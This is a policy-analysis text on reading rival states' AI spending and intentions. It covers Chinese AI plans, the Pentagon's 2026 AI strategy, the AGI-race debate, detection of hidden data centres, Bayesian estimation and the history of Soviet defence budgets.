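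A rough calculation would have raised doubts. Spending 1 trillion yuan over the thirteen years to 2030 would have averaged 77 billion a year, more than Acharya and Arnold's highest later estimate of state spending on AI research in 2018, which was 57.5 billion. If the state had meant to spend 1 trillion every year, AI spending alone would have exceeded the 832.7 billion that central and local governments spent on all science and technology in 2018.

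The industry has since grown past the target. Dear Hueman, a website on AI, attributes the 2025 figure of 1.2 trillion yuan to the industry minister, Li Lecheng. If Li counted the same core industry as the plan, China reached its 2030 target five years early.

The plan contains evidence of the state's intentions, though little of it made headlines. Under a principle translated as "market-dominant", companies were to choose the technical routes, while the government would plan, regulate and provide support. The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and wanted military and civilian researchers to share their results. A foreign defence ministry therefore had good reason to take the plan seriously, even without the trillion-yuan figure.

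The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Governments rarely gain by telling rivals about their weaknesses, so this passage deserves more trust than the goals do. It may still be exaggerated, because officials who want a larger budget have a reason to stress how far behind they are.

Even specialists who read the plan correctly disagreed about it. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the plan, and its four translators published three different views of what it meant. One view was that it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI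 well before the government set any targets. Some of the growth that outsiders credited to the plan would have happened without it.

### What local governments did with the plan

In December 2017 the industry ministry followed with a more detailed action plan for 2018 to 2020, which included concrete metrics for progress, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*. In February 2018 The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* reported signs of implementation at all levels of government, but warned that accounts of China's rise in AI were "often hyped and sensationalized". Cities also set targets for their own AI funds, including the $15 billion funds of Tianjin and Shanghai.

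Later local programmes give a better idea of what officials wanted. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes several. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it promised to pool computing power, open up training data and fund research on large models. Inner Mongolia held a competition for AI applications that drew more than 120 companies. A similar contest in Anhui province attracted over 300 teams, and some winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects there.

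Anhui's condition suggests that its officials wanted to attract businesses, as provinces everywhere do, whatever Beijing's larger purpose was. The same seems true of Liuzhou, a car-making city whose government, Harvard D3 reports, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring the company into local supply chains. That amount is much smaller than a $15 billion fund, but the city actually invested it.

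Local promises are weak confirmation of a national plan, because officials who depend on Beijing for promotion will repeat its vocabulary. Thirty provincial AI plans are therefore not thirty independent signs of intent. Local governments may also lack the money to carry out their plans. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that they are short of cash and that competition between them could waste much of what they do spend.

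### AI Plus and the 2026 five-year plan

China's government first proposed "AI Plus", a drive to use AI throughout the economy, in its work report of March 2024, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The State Council followed with detailed opinions in August 2025, whose main targets were for adoption rather than, as before, the size of an industry. In CSET's translation, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) is to exceed 70 percent by 2027. Geopolitechs gives the 2030 target as over 90 percent.

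It isn't obvious what these are percentages of. Geopolitechs takes the first to mean that over 70 percent of people in China will use such tools daily. Singer (2025) doubts that the policy will work, but his title, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, presents a rate of use for devices and agents as a share of the economy. That is a much larger ambition, since a country could put an AI agent on nearly every phone and still have factories that barely use AI. The slip resembles the one made in 2017.

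The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has more authority. According to CSET, the Communist Party approved a proposal for the plan in October 2025, and the legislature was to prepare a more detailed outline from it in March 2026. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He concludes that AI has gone from a sideshow to a key part of the government's ambitions. He is probably right, but the count exaggerates the change because "AI Plus" is now the name of a policy, and each use of the name adds a mention.

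The verbs are more informative than the count. In Euclera's translation, the planners promise to "accelerate" national computing hubs but only to study the feasibility of the very largest computing clusters. They want to speed up research into cheaper ways to train models, while for "general AI" they speak of "exploring pathways". These verbs aren't binding, but a local official choosing between two projects will know from them which one Beijing wants first.

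Some calls for expansion are also meant to restrain it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres with little regard for power supply or demand. When the planners call for "orderly" construction of computing infrastructure, they are both supporting a build-up and taking back control over where it goes.

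Money does follow the plan, but much of it never appears in a budget as AI spending. According to Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when officials compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Paul Triolo adds that some large banks were aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative firms. These measures could matter more than a new grant programme, but none of them appear in the science budget.

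Readers may next misread two large numbers published alongside the plan. OODA Loop reports that the industry ministry wants 3.8 trillion yuan invested in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Unlike the trillion yuan of 2017, this figure is investment, but companies will presumably supply much of it, and information infrastructure normally includes telephone networks as well as AI computing. The ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity, about four and a half times the capacity in June 2026, is a better measure of its ambition.

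Dear Hueman gives 10 trillion yuan as the new 2030 target for AI-related industries. The State Council set the same 2030 target for "related industries" in 2017. Officials may have changed the definition since, but anyone who reports the 10 trillion as a leap in ambition should explain how it differs from the old target.

Chinese targets are not reliable forecasts either, because results may far exceed a modest target and an ambitious one may never be met. In the DigiChina forum, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace says past clean energy plans tended to "under promise, over deliver". China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in the latest year he counts. But Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, writes in the same forum that the new plan is "long on aspirations and short on specifics", especially on how companies would get access to state research.

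### The Pentagon's pace-setting projects

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy, a six-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders, military commanders and the heads of defence agencies (Department of War, 2026). He repeatedly calls military AI a race, and once an "AI arms race". He tells his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

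The rivalry in such language would be obvious to a Chinese reader, but most of the orders are aimed at American officials who might slow things down. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. A new board can waive rules that don't come from law, and troops are to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also wanted people outside the Pentagon to hear about the strategy, since the Department of War announced it publicly in *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

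The memo names seven "pace-setting projects", which are supposed to show the rest of the department how fast it should work:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with, and against, AI systems |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management and planning |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons faster |
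| Project Grant | Change how the military deters its rivals |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Automate office work |

Hegseth gave each project a single leader, monthly progress reviews and six months to produce a first demonstration. He did not set a budget for any of them, and the money was to come from existing programmes, the 2025 reconciliation law and a reserve the department holds back from other budgets.

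The Department of War gave a figure three months later, when its request for mandatory funds included $500 million in "additional resources" for the pace-setting projects, or about $71 million each if they shared it equally. That is 0.5 percent of the $102.5 billion it requested for autonomy and AI together. The money was for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, so it did not pay for the first demonstrations, which were due by 9 July 2026.

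The uses listed in the request also fit the seven projects poorly. They include automating the department's processes in support of cyber operations, writing intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. These fit Enterprise Agents and perhaps part of the intelligence work, but the list omits swarms, battle management and simulation. The drone request probably covers some of what Swarm Forge needs, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure would support all seven projects. Project Grant may be connected to the secret $2.4 billion line for "AI-enabled deterrence", but the only evidence is the shared word "deterrence".

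The $500 million therefore understates the size of the strategy, and the whole $102.5 billion overstates it. The request does show that the Pentagon was willing to seek some money for the projects by name. By late November, however, the reconciliation bill that was supposed to provide that money had little chance of passing.

Some of Hegseth's orders could take effect without new money. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and told the department to use models free of usage rules that limit lawful military work. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was over such rules, and would not have shown up in any budget line.

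Other orders repeat earlier ones. Hegseth told every part of the department to deliver a catalogue of its data within 30 days, as a May 2021 memo had already required. If he had to repeat the order almost five years later, compliance was probably patchy. Foreign readers can compare a new strategy with old ones to learn which instructions the bureaucracy tends to ignore.

### Is Beijing racing to build general AI?

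Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every mental task. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI first. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), USCC asks Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. The commissioners didn't say how much the program would cost.

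Their chapter contains much evidence that China wants to lead in technology. The evidence runs from Project 596, which produced a Chinese atomic bomb in 1964, through the state research programmes of the 1980s and 1990s to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of 2015. By one newspaper's count, China had met or exceeded 86 percent of that plan's targets by April 2024. On AI, the commissioners found that China was investing heavily and had both government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to develop advanced models. They also found that the United States led in models and computing power.

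One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics objected that the commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race for it. The objection is sound. The record the commissioners describe is weak evidence of a race for AGI, because a government that just wanted better factories, more capable weapons and independence from American chips would have left the same record.

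The commission's defenders made an argument that didn't depend on this evidence. In an interview with Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. The vice chair, Randall Schriver, worried more about complacency than about too little regulation. The warning was easier to believe because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled many Americans with its latest model.

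Kuiken's argument is a case for insurance, and a reasonable person could accept it if coming second would be disastrous and racing were fairly safe. But it is no evidence of what Beijing intends. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States and would have better documents to cite, including the commission's recommendation and Hegseth's memo.

By 2025 there was more material on both sides of the debate over whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation disagrees, arguing that China has aimed for AGI since its 2017 plan, which included research on "general" AI models, and that Beijing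 treats breakthroughs and everyday use as parts of one strategy.

Much of this disagreement is over how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The newsletter High Capacity notes that the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting used the term, and that the Party's newspaper later explained it as AI that isn't limited to specific tasks. Some of Jamestown's evidence is even weaker. Jamestown presents the industry ministry's June 2025 meeting as writing AGI into industrial strategy, but the meeting discussed "general large models", a phrase that would cover an ordinary chatbot. Another main piece of evidence is Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI, which Jamestown concedes did not use the term AGI.

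The 2026 five-year plan made the sceptics' reading harder to maintain. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the planners list AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can no longer safely be read as a synonym for them. She nonetheless considers Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will decide everything. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the tasks for a single year, left AGI out.

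Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. Qian finds that many of them expect general intelligence to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, a slower route than the American idea of AI that writes better AI. A Shanghai notice from April 2025, which Jamestown cites as proof of the city's AGI programme, singled out embodied and brain-inspired intelligence among its fields. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A government could seriously pursue that goal without joining the race the USCC had in mind.

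The absence of the term AGI from a document is poor evidence that nobody is working towards it. Qian reports that MiniMax, a Chinese lab that its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American labs would call that a step towards self-improving AI, but MiniMax hardly used such language. DeepSeek, whose founder openly wants to build AGI, is now partly state-owned, and the Asia Society reports that the state is expected to underwrite its long-term success. Yet DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models for anyone to use, which would be odd if the state wanted AGI for itself alone.

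Company spending doesn't settle the question either. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by four American technology giants for 2026 at $650 billion, nearly five times the $139 billion forecast for 13 Chinese companies. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so their spending might be this low even if their government were desperate to build AGI.

Public evidence through 2026 suggests that Beijing wants AGI explored and AI used everywhere, but only the use of AI has targets and dates. A secret AGI programme could stay out of published plans, as the Manhattan Project did. Without evidence of one, an analyst can watch for a mention of AGI in an annual work report, a deadline or budget for AGI, and a move from feasibility studies to state-directed construction of the largest computing clusters.

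## Checking spending against other evidence

Companies pay for most of the world's advanced AI, so anyone who reads only government budgets misses most of the effort. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital spending for the year to total $720 to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). At that rate, the four companies spend in about seven weeks what the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI for all of fiscal 2027.

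Chinese companies probably outspend their government on AI too. The figure below for Chinese companies is a Rhodium Group forecast, and both government figures come from Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

| Payer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion (four firms, all capital spending) | $139 billion (13 firms, AI infrastructure only) |
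| State | $11.2 billion (federal research on AI and information technology, fiscal 2025) | About $16 billion a year (guidance fund investments in AI-related firms) |

These figures cover slightly different things. The American company total includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If only four-fifths of it went to AI, American companies would still outspend the Chinese ones by about four to one. The $16 billion includes outside investors' money, so the Chinese state puts in less than that. Even China's entire central budget for science, about $62 billion in 2026, is less than half of what Rhodium expects the 13 companies to spend.

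### When company money counts as national effort

Between January and July 2026, four American companies raised their combined spending plans from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion, while the military spending bill in Congress shrank to a fraction of the Pentagon's request. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with new capacity. A foreign analyst who treated company budgets as national policy would have concluded that the US government was speeding up in July and hesitating in October.

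Rivals may treat the abilities of a country's private AI companies as part of its state power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote a finding by Xiao (2025) that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between Google DeepMind's abilities and American state power. These researchers saw private firms' abilities as an extension of the state's. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go. They add that the US government can buy powerful systems from independent companies and may become more closely tied to those companies later.

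Whether to count company money therefore depends on the question. An American official who wants to predict Beijing's reaction should include Google's spending, even if sure that Google acts for its own reasons. A Chinese analyst who wants to know Washington's intentions should include it only to the extent that Washington directs it.

Washington has considerable power to direct companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of others. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, from the research institute Epoch AI, considers how a national project might use that law to expand data centres already planned at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. Raising either site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. But the government has not used the law this way, and Anthropic's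 break with the Pentagon shows that a company can resist if it accepts the consequences. An analyst can look for events that shift control to the state, such as a priority order for chips, a guaranteed purchase or a state shareholding like the one in DeepSeek.

### Evidence that is harder to stage

A government can quickly announce a data centre, but it can't easily fake one that uses as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then study the images along with permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that they estimate power by measuring the chillers and cooling towers.

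Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* applies this method to one site in Nebraska. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site's computing equipment could use 237 megawatts and that the site held chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It put the cost at $9 billion. TechSpot reports that estimates made from cooling equipment alone can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run, so the researchers also use regulatory filings.

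Power is also becoming a less reliable guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 4.5 times as much computing capacity by late 2028 but only two-thirds more power, because newer chips do more with each watt.

The purpose of a site is harder to establish than its size. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it". An employee or a spy could answer that question directly. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with false information, which would make human sources more valuable.

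Chip purchases leave records with the seller as well as the buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the data centres for only 15 percent. TechSpot gives 15 percent as the share still hidden, which is probably an accidental reversal of the figure. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

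Researchers' careers and publications can reveal a change of purpose that satellite images don't show. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that this probably meant a bomb project. Such silence is weaker evidence for AI because companies also keep their methods from competitors. It would be stronger evidence if one team stopped publishing while its colleagues continued, especially if its members had just moved to a military institute. Few plans for monitoring AI give much weight to this kind of evidence. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellites and only two include tracking where researchers work.

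Exercises and deployed systems are better evidence than budgets of how a state would fight. An exercise uses fuel, equipment and soldiers' time, so repeated practice with drone swarms would be better evidence of military interest than the PLA's requests for swarm software. But governments also hold exercises to impress foreigners, so a single televised one may show only what they want others to fear. A system that ordinary units use and repair is the best evidence of capability, but a rival that waits for it loses years in which it could have responded.

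### Could a state hide a large AI project?

As with missing contract notices, failing to find a secret AI project means little unless one would have been visible. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide it. The site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of that size. A site a tenth as large could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container.

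The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives roughly the same limit for them. The think tank IFP recommends that they develop ways to monitor another country's AI computing without its help.

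Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A state might keep such a site off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

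Putting the site under the sea would create other problems. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that cables could supply power and seawater could provide cooling, but that repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A failed connection would be hard to replace in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues consider a disguised industrial building or an underground site a more likely hiding place.

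A project could also split the work among many small sites that occasionally exchange results. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates how many inspections would expose such a project in the United States. The smallest site in the paper has 16 H100s and uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. A business that normally uses at least five times that much power could hide the site behind its own electricity meter, and about 235,000 American sites use that much.

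Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations within two years would take about 130 of these sites. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts, their chance of missing every site is (1 − *f*)¹³⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 2.3 percent, which means roughly 5,300 visits over two years. This is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, while the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would need only 13 sites, so a 95 percent chance of finding at least one would take about 24,000 visits a year. A run of 10²⁷ calculations at a single site would need about 20,000 chips, and only around fifty industrial sites use enough electricity to hide it.

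Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, enter the buildings and recognise the equipment. A rival state could falsify its records and refuse entry, so his numbers apply to a government looking for secret projects at home. A foreign intelligence service would do worse.

Another estimate is optimistic largely because it assumes cooperation. *Introducing Plan A* summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China has the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, 1.5 percent of them is about 17,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to remain unaccounted for worldwide, and their figure is so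 much higher partly because they rely on public information. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it is still substantially uncertain about its model of covert projects.

Finding no sign of a concealed project is stronger evidence against a large project than a small one. Suppose intelligence agencies would find a concealed project of 100,000 chips four times out of five. Finding nothing is then five times as likely if there is no such project as if there is one, which would raise a 50 percent chance that none exists to 83 percent. If the agencies would find a 1,000-chip project only one time in twenty, finding nothing is just 1.05 times as likely if there is no project.

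### Putting numbers on intent

Suppose a rival government announces that it will double its spending on military AI. Based on the government's past behaviour, an analyst initially estimates a 10 percent chance that it is preparing to attack, a 40 percent chance that it is hedging in case other countries get ahead, and a 50 percent chance that it is supporting its own industry.

The analyst then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. To get an explanation's new probability, the analyst multiplies its current probability by these estimates, then divides by the total for all three explanations so that the results add up to 100 percent. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation assumes that one of the three explanations is correct.

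| Step | Preparing to attack | Hedging | Industry policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of the headline | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Probability after the headline** | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of the funding route | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Probability after the funding route** | 4% | 33% | 63% |
| Chance of the guarded site | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| **Probability after the guarded site** | 16% | 64% | 20% |

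The headline changes nothing, however alarming it sounds, because it is equally likely under all three explanations.

The funding route does help distinguish between the explanations. Nearly all the money depends on a one-time law that the legislature hasn't passed, as DAWG's did. The analyst thinks a government preparing for war would want more dependable money, and gives this route a 20 percent chance under that explanation. Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by the chance of this route under it gives 0.02 for war preparation and 0.16 and 0.30 for the other two. Dividing 0.02 by the total of 0.48 gives a probability of about 4 percent that the government is preparing for war.

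Satellite images then show a heavily guarded data centre, with its own power plant, beside a military command post. Such a site is 12 times as likely if the government is preparing to attack as if it is pursuing industry policy, but only twice as likely as if it is hedging. Hedging therefore gains most of the probability that industry policy loses. To separate the two military explanations, the analyst needs evidence of actions that a hedging government would rarely take, such as moving the new weapons to forward bases along with fuel and ammunition.

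A more suspicious analyst who starts at 30 percent for attack, 30 percent for hedging and 40 percent for industry policy would finish at 43, 43 and 14 percent. The two analysts agree about every piece of evidence but disagree about the rival's past behaviour, so arguing over the satellite images won't resolve their disagreement.

Counting the same evidence twice can distort an estimate as much as a bad starting point. If the first analyst later reads a newspaper story based on the same satellite images and treats it as new evidence, the analyst's estimate of the probability of attack doubles from 16 to 32 percent. This mistake is easy to make with data centres because 404 Media, TechSpot, and Koopmanschap and Barten all draw on Epoch AI's work, so they may agree about a site only because they share a source.

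### Competing hypotheses and stated confidence

Intelligence agencies teach a less numerical version of this method. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. In the example above, the headline would fit all three explanations, so it wouldn't help the analyst choose between them. But marking only whether evidence fits wouldn't show that the guarded site is twice as likely under one military explanation as under the other.

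Analysis of competing hypotheses has performed poorly in tests. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with a known answer. Those who used it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. It may have made their judgements less consistent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* that analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their conclusions. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then combining several analysts' judgements, reduced the average error by 61 percent. An agency with five people working on a rival's budget should therefore ask each of them for a separate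 estimate before the group discusses the budget.

Analysts also have to convey how solid their judgement is, and under US intelligence standards they should give its probability separately from their confidence in the evidence behind it. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, so hedging, at 64 percent in the example, is likely. Confidence in that judgement should still be low, because the analyst has seen the site only from above and guessed at how such a government would behave.

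These confidence labels easily get lost in summaries. Recorded Future estimates that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, and calls this a "low-confidence estimate". In its executive summary, it writes that this funding "likely trails" American federal funding by a small margin, but doesn't mention the low confidence. A minister who reads only the summary would think the comparison is more certain than it is.

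### Mirror-imaging and what readers notice

The least reliable numbers in the example are the analyst's guesses about how the rival would act under each explanation. Analysts can easily make the mistake of basing these guesses on what their own government would do, which is known as mirror-imaging. An American might treat one-time money as a sign of weak commitment because Congress often refuses it. In a country where the legislature approves whatever the leadership proposes, the funding route might be equally likely under all three explanations. Leaving the funding route out of the calculation raises the probability of attack from 16 to 29 percent.

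Mirror-imaging may also help explain why Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind as an arm of the American state. A researcher used to companies that follow Party guidance could reasonably expect Google to follow Washington's. Americans can make the opposite mistake by assuming a privately owned Chinese company is free to refuse the PLA. Someone who knows how the rival's ministries and companies work should supply these estimates, preferably before seeing the new evidence.

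*Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) compares the indicators of an adversary's intentions that scholars expected governments to use, such as military capabilities, costly actions and doctrine, with the ones British and American officials used. Leaders in these cases gave weight to their own theories and impressions, so a leader may not act on even a careful estimate. Intelligence agencies preferred what they could count, so better satellite tracking of data centres could lead them to treat a rival's computing capacity as a measure of its hostility.

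Leaders' personal impressions can be right or badly wrong. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their meetings while American intelligence agencies were still pointing to Soviet weapons, and Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler believing Hitler would keep his word. Before a summit on AI, an analyst could ask the leader how a counterpart with hostile plans would behave at the meeting. If the leader would expect the same warmth from a hostile counterpart, then warmth is not evidence of the counterpart's intent.

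## How often spending has misled its readers

An analyst can check an interpretation of a rival's budget only if the rival's records become public, which usually takes decades or the fall of a government. The longest test is the CIA's effort to estimate Soviet military spending, which lasted some forty years. In 1989, the Soviet government replaced its published figure with one several times larger.

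### The official Soviet figure

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet legislature approved between 17 and 18 billion roubles for defence each year. In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, Harrison (2003) calculates that the 1980 sum was 2.8 percent of gross national product and calls the official series "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that planners charged weapons and military research to the budget for developing the national economy, so the defence line covered mostly troops and upkeep.

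The false figure helped Moscow in arms control. From 1973 to 1987, Moscow proposed cuts in military budgets eight times. In 1980, a 10 percent cut from the published budget of 17.1 billion roubles would have been 1.7 billion, or about 3.5 percent of the 48.9 billion in the corrected accounts.

Harrison finds that Soviet military budgets of the 1920s and 1930s were mostly truthful, except from 1931 to 1935. The government falsified them at first to influence the disarmament talks in Geneva, then for two more years to smooth the return to honest accounts. For 1934 it published a figure of 1.7 billion roubles, when the true figure was 5.8 billion. A foreign reader who trusted the series because of its good record would have been misled when the figures mattered most to diplomats.

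In March 1989 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, still maintained that the military received 3 percent of GNP. On 30 May Mikhail Gorbachev, who had announced large troop cuts the previous December, admitted that the figure was 9 percent, or 77.3 billion roubles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported that summer. American intelligence agencies stood by their own, higher estimate.

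The disclosure did not settle what the Soviets had spent. For 1980, Harrison lists estimates that differ by a factor of six.

| Source of the 1980 figure | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as corrected in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
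| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

Even the corrected accounts left out up to 15 billion roubles a year of items with a possible military use, such as investment in arms factories. Steinberg questioned Soviet statisticians and factory managers in 1990 and 1991 and could not get the 1989 total above 133 billion. An apparently secret report from January 1981 contains higher figures than anyone had proposed, but it reached the economist Peter Wiles unsolicited, and Harrison cannot vouch for it. Actual spending was therefore nearly three times the official budget, if not more. The CIA's figure may have been about right or almost twice the true amount.

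### Counting the forces and pricing them

The CIA set aside the official figure and built its own estimate from the physical parts of the Soviet forces, such as missiles, ships, airfields and men. Analysts estimated how many of each the Soviets bought or operated in a year, multiplied each number by a price and added up the results in a computer model with 45 accounts. *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a secret CIA memo on the system as of December 1976, calls this direct costing, or the "building block" approach.

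When analysts estimated the pace of Soviet military construction, their samples covered nearly all missile sites and airfields, but at most a tenth of naval facilities and a twentieth of ground force facilities.

The CIA gave each item a dollar price and a rouble price. The dollar price was what it would cost to build the Soviet design in an American factory, or to pay an American in the same service. The rouble price was supposed to match what Moscow paid, but the CIA knew few real Soviet prices, so for most weapons it estimated the rouble price by multiplying the dollar price by a conversion factor.

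The CIA could not count research and development from satellites, so it estimated the spending from published Soviet totals for science. It had the "lowest confidence" in this estimate, which made up about a fifth of the rouble total. Estimates of Chinese military AI research have the same weakness.

Pricing a foreign army in dollars makes it look larger if it relies on things its own country gets cheaply. As an invented example, suppose a soldier costs $10,000 a year in country A and 1,000 roubles a year in country B, which drafts its soldiers. An aircraft costs $10 million in A and 10 million roubles in B. At these prices, it makes sense for A to buy more aircraft and for B to keep more soldiers.

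| | Soldiers | Aircraft | Cost at A's prices | Cost at B's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 million | 4,000 | $60 billion | 42 billion roubles |
| Country B | 4 million | 2,000 | $60 billion | 24 billion roubles |

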